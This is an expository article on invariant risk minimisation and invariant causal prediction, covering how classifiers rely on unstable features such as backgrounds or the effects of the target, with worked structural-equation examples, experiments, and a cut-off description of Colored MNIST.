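# Invariant risk minimisation and its limits when the effects of the target are intervened on

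## Prediction across environments, and the causes and effects of the target

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a method of training a machine-learning model on data from several sources so that its predictions stay accurate on new sources. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) as a way to find a single prediction rule that is the best available in every training source at once. Such a rule should not rely on patterns that are strong in one source and weak in another, so the hope is that the method will discard them. The idea comes from causal statistics, where researchers have long known that the relation between a quantity and its direct causes tends to stay the same when the surroundings change. Whether the method also discards the effects of the quantity being predicted depends on what changed between the sources.

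Arjovsky and colleagues motivate the method with a classifier that tells cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a neural network can reach a low training error by classifying the landscape. It then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach. The example goes back to Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018). *Recognition in Terra Incognita* reports their test of a commercial image tagger on photographs of cows. For a cow in an alpine pasture, the tagger returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but not "cow". Beery and colleagues also measured the problem with camera traps, which photograph passing animals from a fixed position. Their classifier mislabelled 19% of images from its training locations and 41% of images from other locations in the same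 region.

Newer models still rely on the background. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 vision models on objects pasted onto progressively less related scenes. Accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 percentage points between the most and the least related scenes. When they removed the object, six representative models still predicted its class 13.3% of the time on average.

### Environments, risk and the worst case

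An environment is a labelled source or condition of data, such as a country, a hospital or a period of time. Each environment has its own joint distribution of the inputs X and the target Y, the variable to be predicted. In the cow example, 80% of the cows photographed in one country might stand on pasture, and 90% in another. This difference is evidence that the link between cows and grass is unstable. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that researchers usually destroy this evidence by shuffling all their data together before training.

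The risk of a predictor f in environment e is its expected loss there:

R^e(f) = E[ℓ(f(X^e), Y^e)],

where ℓ might be the squared difference between prediction and truth. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over the pooled data, so each environment counts in proportion to its number of examples. That is a sensible aim if future data will resemble the pool. Arjovsky and colleagues set a more demanding one, which is to minimise the worst risk over all environments that could arise:

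R^OOD(f) = max over e in E_all of R^e(f).

OOD stands for "out of distribution". The set E_all contains the training environments and every hypothetical one that the problem allows, so nobody can compute this maximum from data. An obvious substitute is the highest risk over the training environments alone. For any predictor, this equals the highest risk over all mixtures of those environments, as Freni, Fries and colleagues (2025) explain in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*. Mixing the two countries above can produce a collection with 85% of cows on pasture, but not one with 10%. Drawing any conclusion about a collection with 10% requires an assumption about how environments come to differ, which causal models supply.

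### Structural equations and interventions

A structural equation model is a set of equations that generates each variable from its direct causes and independent noise. The equations are assignments, written with an arrow. If Y ← X₁ + N, then changing X₁ changes Y, but forcing Y to a new value leaves X₁ unchanged. A variable's parents are its direct causes, its children are its direct effects, and its descendants are all its effects, direct and indirect. A variable's mechanism is its own equation together with its noise. The models here contain no loops, so no variable is its own descendant.

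An intervention changes the mechanism of one or more variables and leaves the other mechanisms alone. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, define several kinds. One kind fixes a variable at a chosen value, so its parents no longer affect it. Another keeps the variable's equation but shifts the noise or scales its spread. Each intervention yields a new joint distribution, and hence a new environment. The change passes down to the altered variable's descendants, even though their own mechanisms stay the same.

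Arjovsky and colleagues use this language to define E_all. Interventions on the inputs may be arbitrarily strong, but the average of the target Y given its parents must not change, and the variance of Y given its parents must stay within a finite range.

### One cause, one effect

Their first example has one parent and one child of the target:

X₁ ← noise of variance s

Y ← X₁ + N, where N has variance s

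X₂ ← Y + M, where M has variance 1

All the noise terms are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. The two training environments have s = 10 and s = 20. The task is to predict Y from X₁ and X₂ using a linear rule aX₁ + bX₂ and squared loss.

Substituting the equations into Y − aX₁ − bX₂ gives the error as (1 − a − b)X₁ + (1 − b)N − bM. The three terms are independent, so the risk is the sum of their variances:

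risk = (1 − a − b)²s + (1 − b)²s + b².

Setting a = 1 − b removes the first term. The remainder, (1 − b)²s + b², is smallest when b = s/(s + 1), so a = 1/(s + 1). (Arjovsky and colleagues print σ in these formulas, but the algebra gives the variance, σ².) The best coefficients on (X₁, X₂) are therefore (1/11, 10/11) in the first environment and (1/21, 20/21) in the second. A rule that uses only X₁ has b = 0 and risk (1 − a)²s + s, so its best a is 1 for every s. If the rule uses only X₂, its best coefficient is 2s/(2s + 1), which changes from 20/21 in the first environment to 40/41 in the second.

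Neither training environment changes the equation for X₂. The regression coefficient on X₂ still differs between them because the variance of N differs, which changes how much of the variation in the target X₁ leaves unexplained.

The child X₂ gets a large weight because it contains the whole of Y, including N, with only noise of variance 1 added, whereas the parent X₁ carries no information about N. With s = 10, the best rule on both variables has a risk of 10/11, or about 0.91, against 10 for the parent alone. More generally, Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, note that in a single environment the predictor with the lowest risk is the one built on the target's Markov blanket, which consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents.

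ERM also puts most of the weight on the child, because this lowers the risk. On equal amounts of data from the two environments, it returns the coefficients for s = 15, which are (1/16, 15/16). Their average risk is 0.94, against 15 for the parent rule. Minimising the higher of the two training risks is slightly worse, because it puts even more weight on the child. The risk increases with s for any coefficients, so the second environment always has the higher risk, and the solution is (1/21, 20/21).

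Suppose s = 10 in a test environment where someone intervenes on X₂. The table gives the risk of the ERM rule, X₁/16 + 15X₂/16, and of the parent rule, whose prediction is X₁.

| Equation for X₂ in the test environment | Risk of the ERM rule | Risk of the parent rule |
|---|---|---|
| X₂ ← Y + M (unchanged) | 0.92 | 10 |
| X₂ ← 0 (fixed value) | 18.8 | 10 |
| X₂ ← Y + M + 10 (shift) | 88.8 | 10 |
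| X₂ ← Y + M, with M of variance 100 (changed noise) | 87.9 | 10 |
| X₂ ← −Y + M (reversed effect) | 73.6 | 10 |

If the intervention shifts X₂ by less than about 3.2, the ERM rule still has the lower risk, so someone who expects only small disturbances has good reason to keep the child X₂ as a predictor. The worst-case goal, however, allows interventions of any size. Arjovsky and colleagues mention X₂ ← 10⁶, which raises the ERM rule's risk to nearly 9 × 10¹¹. Among linear rules aX₁ + bX₂, only a = 1, b = 0 keeps the worst-case risk finite, because interventions can make either X₁ or X₂ arbitrarily large. Even that rule's worst-case risk is finite only because the variance of N is limited.

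Chest X-rays contain a real child of this kind. A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, and doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, which shows up in the image. The disease is the target and the drain is its effect. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained an ordinary ERM classifier on data in which three quarters of the images with a pneumothorax also showed a drain. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one. The score was 0.995 on test images where the presence of a drain matched the diagnosis, but fell to 0.23 where it didn't, far below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. These test sets are deliberately extreme, but a milder change also hurts performance. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), which used two public X-ray collections, found that classifiers did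 worse once it excluded the images with drains. A hospital that wants to find untreated patients is in much the same position, since none of them has a drain yet.

### Two senses of "spurious"

Most authors would call both the grass and the drain spurious features, but their causal relations to their targets differ. Grass in a photograph neither makes the animal a cow nor results from its being one. The two are associated because of where people take pictures, whereas a pneumothorax leads doctors to insert a drain.

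In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one that arises by coincidence or because a third variable drives both quantities. Machine-learning researchers seldom use the term this way. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found that 4% used a causal definition, while 44% called a correlation spurious because it fails to generalise to new data. Arjovsky and colleagues similarly call a correlation spurious if one does not expect it to hold in future as it held in the past. The image benchmark *Spawrious* (2023) is closer to the statistical sense because it starts from features that accompany a class but are neither its cause nor its effect.

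A correlation can be spurious in either sense without being spurious in the other. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which vary together because the moon drives both. A statistician would call that correlation spurious, yet it is steady enough to predict with. An effect of the target is the opposite case, because its relation to the target is causal but may change. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) make this objection in a footnote to *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. They write that if the label causes the feature, the resulting correlation is not spurious, and they avoid the word. The danger to a predictor is spurious dependence in the second sense, meaning reliance on a feature whose relation to the target changes between environments. Such a relation may vanish in a later environment or, as Rosenfeld and colleagues warn, reverse.

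This affects the choice of remedy, because dropping every non-causal association would remove the grass but keep the drain. A rule that instead drops unstable associations would remove the drain only if the instability is detectable in the training data.

### Why the parents are safe

Suppose that interventions may alter any variable except Y, and that the noise in Y is independent of Y's parents. Then the distribution of Y given its parents is the same in every environment. This follows because Y is a fixed function of its parents and its noise, so given the parents' values, only the noise can vary. Neither the function nor the distribution of the noise depends on the environment. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, calls the proof trivial and traces the observation to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943. Peters and colleagues prove it for linear models and add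 that an intervention may even change the causal links among the other variables.

A prediction rule based on the parents therefore stays correct under any such intervention, however large. Kühne and colleagues show that if the noise is added to a function of the parents, the rule's accuracy also stays constant, with a risk under squared loss equal to the variance of the noise in every environment. With other kinds of noise, the best rule based on the parents is still the same in every environment, but its risk can vary with the parents' values.

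The example with X₁ and X₂ satisfies only a weaker version of the condition. N has a different variance in each of the two environments, so the mechanism of Y changes, and the risk of the parent rule rises from 10 to 20. The average of Y given X₁ stays the same, so the coefficient remains 1. Arjovsky and colleagues deliberately allow for this case because noise levels vary in real data and the best prediction does not depend on them.

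The parent rule is safe, but it does not necessarily have the lowest risk. It has the lowest worst-case risk only if the interventions are strong enough. For linear models, *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) shows that it is enough for the interventions to create unbounded variation in every direction of the input space. The guarantee concerns the true relation between Y and its parents. In practice, a model that has estimated this relation over a narrow range of parent values must extrapolate when an intervention pushes the parents outside that range.

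The larger difficulty is that the argument starts with known causes and shows that predictions from them are stable, whereas a learner has to use data from several environments to infer which variables are parents. Stability alone is not enough to identify them. In the example above, a rule that ignores both inputs and always predicts zero is equally stable, since Y averages zero in both environments. Invariant causal prediction, the method of Peters and colleagues, tests subsets of the measured variables. IRM is meant for inputs such as pixels, where the causes of the target may not be among the measured variables and the model has to construct its own features before it can find a stable rule.

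## Testing subsets of variables for invariance

Invariant causal prediction (ICP) searches for the parents of the target by testing which subsets of the inputs predict it in a stable way. A subset S is an invariant set if the distribution of the target Y given the variables in S is the same in every environment. In a linear model, this means that regressing Y on S gives the same coefficients everywhere, and that the residuals (the differences between Y and its predicted value) have the same distribution everywhere. Peters and colleagues turn this into a procedure:

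1. Take a subset S of the inputs, starting with the empty set, and regress Y on it.
2. Test whether the coefficients and the spread of the residuals agree across the training environments.
3. Accept S if the test finds no significant difference, then repeat for every other subset.
4. Return the variables that appear in all the accepted subsets. If the test rejects every subset, return the empty set.

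The test has two versions. The more thorough version fits the regression on all environments but one and checks its predictions in the one left out. The faster version fits a single regression to the pooled data and compares the mean and variance of its residuals between environments. Neither version requires the user to know which variables were intervened on.

### The procedure on the running example

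The table shows ICP applied to the example with one parent X₁ and one child X₂ of the target Y. In every row, X₁ and the noise N in Y both have variance 10 in the first environment, and the noise M in X₂ has variance 1. Only the second environment differs between rows. The results assume enough data for every test to give the right answer.

| Change in the second environment | Accepted subsets | Intersection | Most predictive accepted subset |
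|---|---|---|---|
| None | All four | Empty | {X₁, X₂} |
| Variance of X₁ rises to 20 | {X₁}, {X₁, X₂} | {X₁} | {X₁, X₂} |
| Variance of M rises to 100 | Empty set, {X₁} | Empty | {X₁} |
| Variance of X₁ rises to 20 and of M to 100 | {X₁} | {X₁} | {X₁} |
| Variances of X₁ and N rise to 20 | None | Empty | None |

When only the variance of X₁ rises, the variance of Y goes from 20 to 30, so the test rejects the empty set. It also rejects {X₂}, because the coefficient of X₂ changes from 20/21 to 30/31. The parent, X₁, passes with a coefficient of 1 and a residual variance of 10 in both environments. {X₁, X₂} also passes, with coefficients (1/11, 10/11) in both environments, because these depend only on the variances of N and M, which don't change. The intersection of the passing sets still excludes the child, X₂, because {X₁} is one of them.

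When only the variance of M rises, nothing upstream of Y changes, so Y has the same distribution in both environments and the empty set passes the test. The output must then be empty, whatever other subsets the test accepts.

### Why the intersection contains only parents

If the test wrongly rejects an invariant set with probability at most α, for example 5%, then ICP returns only parents of Y with probability at least 1 − α. This is because the full set of parents is invariant and is one of the subsets that ICP tests, so the test accepts it with probability at least 1 − α. ICP returns the intersection of all accepted sets, which contains only parents whenever the full set of parents is accepted.

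The guarantee therefore depends on a single test, even if ICP runs thousands. Mistakenly accepting other subsets can only shrink the output. The argument also holds if no environment changed a child of the target, so the guarantee excludes children from the output even when the training data contain no sign that they are unstable.

The proof requires the parents of Y to be an invariant set. This rules out interventions on Y (including changes to its noise) and hidden common causes of Y and its parents. In an example from Peters and colleagues, a hidden variable affects both Y and its only measured parent, and the environments also change that parent. No subset is invariant, so ICP returns no variables.

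### Which interventions reveal all the parents

For linear models with normally distributed noise, Peters and colleagues prove that several designs are sufficient. One fixes each input, in its own environment, at a value other than its usual mean. Another shifts or rescales the noise of each input in turn. A single extra environment is also enough if it randomly shifts or rescales the noise of all the inputs at once.

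None of these is necessary. One intervention on one parent is enough to recover every parent if all the other parents are direct causes of it, except at exceptional coefficient values. *Invariant Ancestry Search* (Mogensen, Thams and Peters, 2022) gives an exact rule, assuming that no effects cancel out. ICP recovers a parent if the environments directly change that parent, or if they change another direct or indirect cause of Y that the parent directly affects. Changes to the children of Y never help recover a parent, which is why the row with only M changed has an empty output. *Active Invariant Causal Prediction* (Gamella and Heinze-Deml, 2020) uses similar results to choose the next experiment.

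Even with ideal environments, the parents of Y need not be the only invariant set. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) shows that the invariant sets are exactly those that contain all the parents and no descendants of Y, provided the environments break the invariance of every set that lacks a parent and every set that contains a descendant. The parents are therefore the smallest invariant set, and adding an irrelevant variable to them preserves invariance. Either condition can fail without the other. In the running example, changing only X₁ leaves a set with a descendant invariant, while changing only M leaves the empty set invariant.

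### Empty answers and long searches

An empty output contains no mistakes, so ICP can meet its guarantee without finding anything. In simulations, *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) found that ICP returned the empty set most of the time when there were few environments. Small samples have a similar effect. Patel ran a non-linear version on simulated data with four parents, after narrowing 1,000 inputs down to ten. With a sample size of 500, it accepted an average of 25 of the 210 four-variable subsets, and their intersection was empty. With a sample size of 2,000, it accepted four subsets, and the output began to overlap substantially with the true parents.

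Mogensen and colleagues recover more causes by taking a union instead of an intersection. They find the invariant sets that contain no smaller invariant set, then return every variable that appears in any of them. With enough data, the result contains only direct and indirect causes of Y. But the test must reliably reject sets that are not invariant, which ICP's guarantee does not require.

Correlated inputs can also make the intersection of the accepted subsets empty. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* (Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen, 2017) analysed national fertility rates with continents as environments. The test accepted three subsets. One contained only under-five mortality, and the other two contained infant mortality along with economic and social variables. The two mortality rates are so closely correlated that either can replace the other, so no variable appears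 in all three subsets. We can still conclude, at the chosen error rate, that at least one of the two rates is a parent.

Their non-linear extension replaces the comparison of coefficients with a test of whether Y is independent of the environment label, given S. The version they found most robust fits a flexible model to the pooled data and compares its residuals across environments. Linear tests can fail badly on non-linear data, and Heinze-Deml and colleagues construct a case where the only subset that passes the linear test includes a child of Y. But non-linear tests often fail to detect the causes when Y has more than two parents, and no useful test has the intended error rate for every kind of continuous data. Patel compared several test designs that should have rejected the true parents in 5% of runs. On linear data, one rejected them in 49% of runs and another in every run. Large differences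 between environments make these errors more likely, although they also make non-invariant sets easier to detect.

The search also takes a lot of computation, because each additional input doubles the number of subsets. Peters and colleagues tested all 8,192 subsets of 13 variables in a study of who completes a university degree, and accepted 1,565 of them. Thirty variables would have over a billion subsets. Users can first discard inputs that do not help to predict Y. The guarantee still holds approximately if this screening rarely discards a parent of Y. Adding one variable at a time is less reliable. In a simulation with two parents, *sHAIL-Causal* (2026) found that one parent alone looked slightly less invariant than the empty set, so a search that accepts only improvements would never reach the pair.

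### A test on yeast genes

Peters and colleagues applied ICP to the activity of 6,170 yeast genes. One environment contained 160 samples of ordinary yeast, and the other drew on 1,479 strains that each lacked a single gene. For each target gene, they preselected ten candidate causes and tested subsets of up to three. They checked each predicted cause using the strain lacking that gene, which they had kept out of the training data. They counted the prediction as correct if the target's activity in that strain fell in the top or bottom 1% of its normal range.

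Peters and colleagues could check eight of ICP's predictions, and six were correct. Random guessing would be right 9.2% of the time, and none of the rival methods got more than two of its top eight right. Eight is a small sample, and the success rate depended on the settings. When Peters and colleagues relaxed their requirement for how well a model must fit, ICP made 21 predictions, and nine were correct.

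### When the noise in the target changes

The last row of the table is the example as Arjovsky and colleagues set it up. The parent's coefficient stays the same but the residual variance doubles, so ICP rejects the parent set. They conclude that matching residual distributions is unsuitable for this problem. They also object that the search grows exponentially and that ICP applies only to linear models, although Heinze-Deml and colleagues had already extended it to nonlinear ones.

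With unlimited data, the changing noise does little harm, because ICP rejects every other subset too and returns nothing. With a limited sample, ICP can wrongly return the child, X₂, as the only cause. In the faster version of the test, the residual variances in the two environments are 0.92 and 0.96 for {X₁, X₂}, and 0.96 and 0.98 for {X₂}. With 1,000 observations per environment, the test would usually miss such small differences but easily reject the empty set and {X₁}, the parent alone. ICP would then return the intersection of the two remaining subsets, which is {X₂}.

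One remedy is to require only that the average of Y given S be the same in every environment, and to ignore the spread. Patel notes that IRM relies on this weaker condition. In the example, the parent then passes, but so does the empty set, since Y averages zero in every environment. Their intersection is again empty, so a method that uses the weaker condition has to choose between invariant sets in some other way.

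### Choosing the most predictive invariant set

Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, use the accepted subsets to predict in new environments rather than to identify causes. They run a similar search but keep the accepted subset with the lowest error on held-out training data. If the training environments are identical, this procedure uses all the inputs, while ICP returns none.

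They justify this choice by proving a worst-case guarantee. Across all test environments where the distribution of Y given the chosen subset S is the same as in training, the average of Y given S has the lowest worst-case squared error of any continuous prediction rule. This is because in some of these environments the remaining inputs are independent of both S and Y, so they don't help predict Y. The theorem requires S to stay invariant in the test environment, which training data cannot confirm.

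A child of the target can break that requirement. When only the variance of X₁ changes during training, the most predictive invariant set is {X₁, X₂}. If a test environment then shifts X₂ by 10, the risk of this set rises from 0.91 to 83.6, while the parent's stays at 10. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues observed the same behaviour in simulations. Their procedure usually excluded non-causal inputs that were intervened on in training, but usually kept other non-causal inputs. They state that it can exclude only inputs whose distribution shifts between training environments. With ideal tests, the procedure selects the stable blanket, which is the most informative invariant set that leaves out the children changed in training and their descendants.

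Intersecting is safer for causal claims but not always better for prediction. If only M changes, ICP returns nothing, whereas the most predictive accepted subset is the parent. ICP may also return only some of the parents, and Mogensen and colleagues point out that such a set need not be invariant.

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues tested their approach on the same yeast data, predicting a gene's activity in strains where another gene was missing. In 269 problems, the missing gene was strongly correlated with the target but was not a cause of it. Regression on the invariant subset made fewer severe errors in these problems than regression on the pooled data. It also gave reasonable predictions in 39 problems where the missing gene was a cause, and pooling worked well there too. On a data set about schools, it did no better than pooling, possibly because the environments in that data differed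 too little.

IRM also minimises training risk among invariant predictors, which can favour keeping a child of the target whose mechanism did not change during training.

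## The invariant risk minimisation objective and its practical penalty

Like the search for the most predictive invariant set, IRM looks for the stable rule with the lowest training risk, but it is not limited to selecting from the measured inputs. It splits a predictor into a representation Φ, which computes features from the input X, and a final rule w, which turns those features into a prediction, w(Φ(X)). The representation can be a neural network, a linear map or a selection of inputs.

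Arjovsky (2021), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, points out that no fixed subset of an image's pixels can have a stable relation to the label, because the object appears in different pixels in different photographs. The running example has the same difficulty if the instruments record U = X₁ + X₂ and V = X₁ − X₂ instead of the parent X₁ and the child X₂. The coefficient of Y on U alone is 30/51 in the environment with s = 10 and 60/101 in the one with s = 20. The coefficient on V also changes, whether V is used alone or with U. A search over subsets therefore finds nothing useful, even though (U + V)/2 is exactly the parent X₁.

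### One final rule for every environment

Φ and w form an invariant predictor across a set of environments if no other final rule would do better with the same features in any of them. In symbols,

w ∈ argmin over w̄ of R^e(w̄ ∘ Φ), for every environment e,

where w̄ ranges over all permitted final rules and w̄ ∘ Φ means applying Φ and then w̄.

For two common losses, this is a condition on averages. Under squared loss, the best prediction from the features is the mean of Y given those features. Under cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a classifier gives to the true class, the best prediction is the true probability of each class given the features. A single final rule can therefore be optimal everywhere exactly when

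E[Y^e | Φ(X^e) = h] = E[Y^e′ | Φ(X^e′) = h]

for every pair of environments e and e′ and every feature value h that occurs in both. In classification this makes the whole distribution of Y given the features the same. In regression it fixes only the mean, so the noise in Y may vary.

The condition applies only to feature values that occur in more than one environment. A representation that never takes the same value in two environments therefore satisfies it automatically, however unstable its features are.

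IRM then selects the invariant predictor with the lowest total training risk:

minimise over Φ and w: Σ R^e(w ∘ Φ), summed over the training environments,

subject to: w ∈ argmin over w̄ of R^e(w̄ ∘ Φ) for every training environment e.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) expresses the same problem as minimising total risk over the set of invariant predictors. In the running example, the parent rule and the rule that always predicts zero are both invariant, but the parent rule is the better of the two under this objective because its total risk is 30, compared with 60 for the zero rule.

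The problem has two levels because each constraint contains its own minimisation. Changing Φ changes the best final rule in every environment, which makes the problem impractical to solve directly for a neural network. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore derive a simpler version, called IRMv1.

### From a constraint to a penalty

*Invariant Risk Minimization* first replaces the constraint with a penalty D(w, Φ, e), which measures how far w is from optimal in environment e. The new objective is the sum of R^e(w ∘ Φ) + λD(w, Φ, e) over the training environments. The number λ sets the weight of invariance relative to training risk.

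If the final rule is linear and the loss is squared error, the best rule in environment e has a formula:

w_e = E[Φ(X)Φ(X)ᵀ]⁻¹ E[Φ(X)Y].

An obvious penalty is the squared distance between w and w_e, but it behaves badly near the correct representation. Take the representation Φ(X) = (X₁, cX₂), where c scales the child, and let w = (1, 0), which uses only the parent. The right answer is c = 0. For any other c, the best final rule in the running example is (1/(s + 1), s/((s + 1)c)), because least squares compensates for a smaller second feature with a larger coefficient. As c approaches zero, that coefficient goes to infinity, and so does the penalty.

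The remedy is to avoid inverting the matrix. The optimal w satisfies the normal equations of least squares, E[ΦΦᵀ]w = E[ΦY], so the penalty can measure how badly w violates them:

D_lin(w, Φ, e) = ‖E[Φ(X)Φ(X)ᵀ]w − E[Φ(X)Y]‖².

In the example, this equals c²s², which is smooth and reaches zero at c = 0. The table shows each penalty summed over the two training environments.

| c | Squared distance to the best final rule | Violation of the normal equations |
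|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.75 | 50,000 |
| 1 | 3.47 | 500 |
| 0.1 | 175 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 17,336 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

An optimiser that reduces the distance step by step would move towards larger c, and so towards the child. (At c = 0 the second coefficient is arbitrary, and the table uses the smallest solution.) Arjovsky and colleagues found that even heavily regularising the regression did not fix the problem.

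### Why the final rule can be the number 1

Rescaling can make the new penalty, D_lin, arbitrarily small without making the model any more invariant. For example, dividing all the features by ten and multiplying w by ten leaves the predictions unchanged but reduces D_lin to a hundredth of its value.

Fixing w in advance closes the loophole without reducing expressive power, because the representation can absorb any invertible change to the features. The fixed rule could even be (1, 0, …, 0), which uses only the first feature. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a single feature is enough for linear predictors.

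Let v be the coefficients of the whole predictor, so that its output is vᵀX. If the output is multiplied by a number t, the risk in environment e changes at the rate vᵀ∇R^e(v) at t = 1, where ∇R^e(v) is the gradient of the risk. If this rate isn't zero in some environment, rescaling the output would lower the risk there. Any linear final rule can rescale its output, so the rule isn't optimal in that environment and the predictor isn't invariant. Conversely, if the rate is zero in every environment, let Φ be the output vᵀX and let w = 1. For a convex loss, a zero slope means a minimum, so w = 1 is optimal in every environment. The linear invariant predictors are therefore exactly those that satisfy vᵀ∇R^e(v) = 0 in every environment.

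This gives the practical objective. Φ now stands for the entire predictor, and w is a dummy multiplier fixed at 1:

minimise over Φ: Σ [ R^e(Φ) + λ‖∇_w R^e(w · Φ) at w = 1‖² ].

For squared loss and a single output, the gradient is 2(E[Φ²] − E[ΦY]), so the penalty is four times the squared violation of the normal equations. The gradient form also works for cross-entropy and other convex losses. If the model has several outputs, the same multiplier applies to all of them.

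A penalty of zero means that rescaling the output would not lower the risk in any environment. Some other adjustment might still lower it, so a predictor can satisfy IRMv1 without satisfying the full definition. The simplest example is a predictor that always outputs zero, which has zero penalty even if the mean of Y differs between environments. Arjovsky and colleagues expect the risk term to rule out this predictor, but leave open whether the two terms together rule out all other non-invariant predictors. Arjovsky adds that the gradient test does not extend to non-linear final rules, where a zero gradient may mark a saddle point instead of a minimum.

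### Estimating the penalty from small batches

Neural networks learn from small random batches of examples, and each batch gives a noisy estimate of the gradient. Squaring that estimate overstates the squared gradient, on average, by the variance of the noise.

The error can reverse the ranking of two rules. In the running example with s = 10, the true penalty is 0 for the parent rule and 0.34 for the ERM rule X₁/16 + 15X₂/16. With batches of 100 examples, the squared batch gradient averages 4 for the parent rule and about 1.1 for the ERM rule. The parent rule looks worse because its larger prediction errors make its gradient noisier.

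Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this by computing the gradient on two independent batches from the same environment and multiplying the two gradients. The noise in the two batches is independent, so the product equals the true penalty on average. A single product may be negative, even though the true penalty never is.

### The penalty on the running example

For the rule aX₁ + bX₂, half the gradient in an environment with parameter s is

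s[(a + b)(a + b − 1) + b(b − 1)] + b².

The parent rule has a = 1 and b = 0, so the gradient is zero for every s. For the ERM rule, the gradient is 0.59 when s = 10 and −0.59 when s = 20. The signs differ because the rule's output is about 1.5% too large in the first environment and 0.8% too small in the second. The squared gradients add up to a total penalty of 0.69.

Two environments are enough to single out the parent here. If the expression is zero for both values of s, then the part in square brackets and b² must both be zero, so b = 0 and a(a − 1) = 0. The only linear rules with no penalty are therefore the parent rule and the zero rule, and the parent rule has half the risk of the zero rule.

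A finite λ gives a compromise. These are the rules that minimise the IRMv1 objective in the example, with unlimited data:

| λ | Coefficient of the parent X₁ | Coefficient of the child X₂ | Average training risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 5.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 11.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 14.2 |
| Limit as λ grows | 1 | 0 | 15 |

The child's weight, b, shrinks slowly because, near the parent rule, the penalty grows only with the fourth power of b if a adjusts to match. A small weight on the child therefore adds almost nothing to the penalty. Any nonzero weight still leaves the worst-case risk infinite, though a moderate intervention does much less damage than under ERM.

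The objective is fairly easy to optimise in this example, but in general it isn't convex, even for linear predictors. The rules with zero penalty can form several separate groups, one of which contains the zero rule, so the result of training can depend on where it starts.

### Invariance over every allowed environment

The predictor is meant to work in every environment in E_all, not only the training environments. An allowed intervention must create no causal loops, preserve the mean of Y given its parents, and keep its variance within a finite range. Arjovsky and colleagues let everything else change, including which inputs cause which. Arjovsky gives the example of rerouting a fluid from one city to another, which creates a new causal link. Subtracting a suitable baseline from the risk in each environment would make the limit on the variance unnecessary.

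Invariance across all of E_all identifies the parents of Y. Arjovsky proves this when the mechanism of Y stays fixed, and describes the extension to changing noise as straightforward. Three properties of a predictor are equivalent: it is invariant across E_all, it equals the mean of Y given Y's parents, and it has the lowest possible worst-case risk with a final rule that is optimal in every environment.

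The main step of the proof uses interventions that fix all the inputs at once. For any input x, one of the allowed environments sets every input to its value in x. The inputs then carry no further information, so the best prediction is the mean of Y in that environment, which depends only on the parents' values in x. An invariant predictor must be optimal in this environment, so it must return that mean at x. Since this holds for every x, it determines the whole predictor.

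In the running example, fixing X₁ at 5 makes Y average 5, so the zero rule is no longer optimal. Setting X₁ to 0 and X₂ to a million makes Y average 0, which rules out any weight on the child, X₂. Neither environment is in the training data.

Arjovsky notes that with only some of these interventions, more predictors are invariant, and the causal one is just one of them. The thesis also gives a bound on the loss in test environments. It assumes that the loss never exceeds C and that the distribution of Y given the features differs by at most δ between any two environments in E_all, measured by total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability of any event). If the expected training loss is at most ε for every value of the features, then the expected loss in any test environment is at most ε + Cδ. Training data can show that ε is small, but not that δ is small across unobserved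 environments. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance in training carries over to all of E_all if the training environments are numerous and varied enough.

### The synthetic experiment

The 2019 paper tested IRMv1 in two experiments. One enlarged the running example by giving X₁ and X₂ ten dimensions each. Arjovsky and colleagues built eight set-ups from three choices:

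- The model received either the original inputs or a scrambled version, in which an orthogonal matrix had mixed the causes and effects together.
- The data either had no hidden variables or had a ten-dimensional hidden variable that affected X₁, Y and X₂.
- The noise that varied between environments was either that of the target Y or that of its child X₂.

Each set-up had three training environments, with noise parameters of 0.2, 2 and 5, and 1,000 samples from each. The experiment used the environment with parameter 5 to choose λ. It compared IRMv1 with ERM and ICP on the error in the estimated coefficients of the causes and on the size of the coefficients of the effects, which should be zero.

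IRMv1 did best overall, and in most cases its coefficients were orders of magnitude more accurate than ERM's. ICP tended to reject most inputs, so it made large errors on the causes but small ones on the effects. A method that rejects every input has zero error on the effects.

The comparison disadvantages ICP more than it appears to, because only the set-up with the original inputs, no hidden variables and constant noise in Y meets ICP's assumptions, out of eight set-ups in total. The experiment is good evidence that IRMv1 can handle mixed inputs and changing noise in small linear problems, conditions ICP was not designed for. The results with hidden variables are more surprising, since those set-ups also violate the assumptions behind the theory of IRM.

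### Coloured digits

The better-known experiment, Colored MNIST, uses images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. Arjovsky and colleagues generated each example as follows:

1. Give the image a preliminary label of 0 if the digit is between 0 and 4, and 1 if it is between 5 and 9.
2. Flip this label with probability 0.25 to obtain the target Y.
3. Copy Y to a colour variable Z, flipping it with a probability that depends on the environment: 0.2 and 0.1 in the two training environments, and 0.9 in the test environment.
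4. Colour the digit red if Z = 1 and green if Z = 0.

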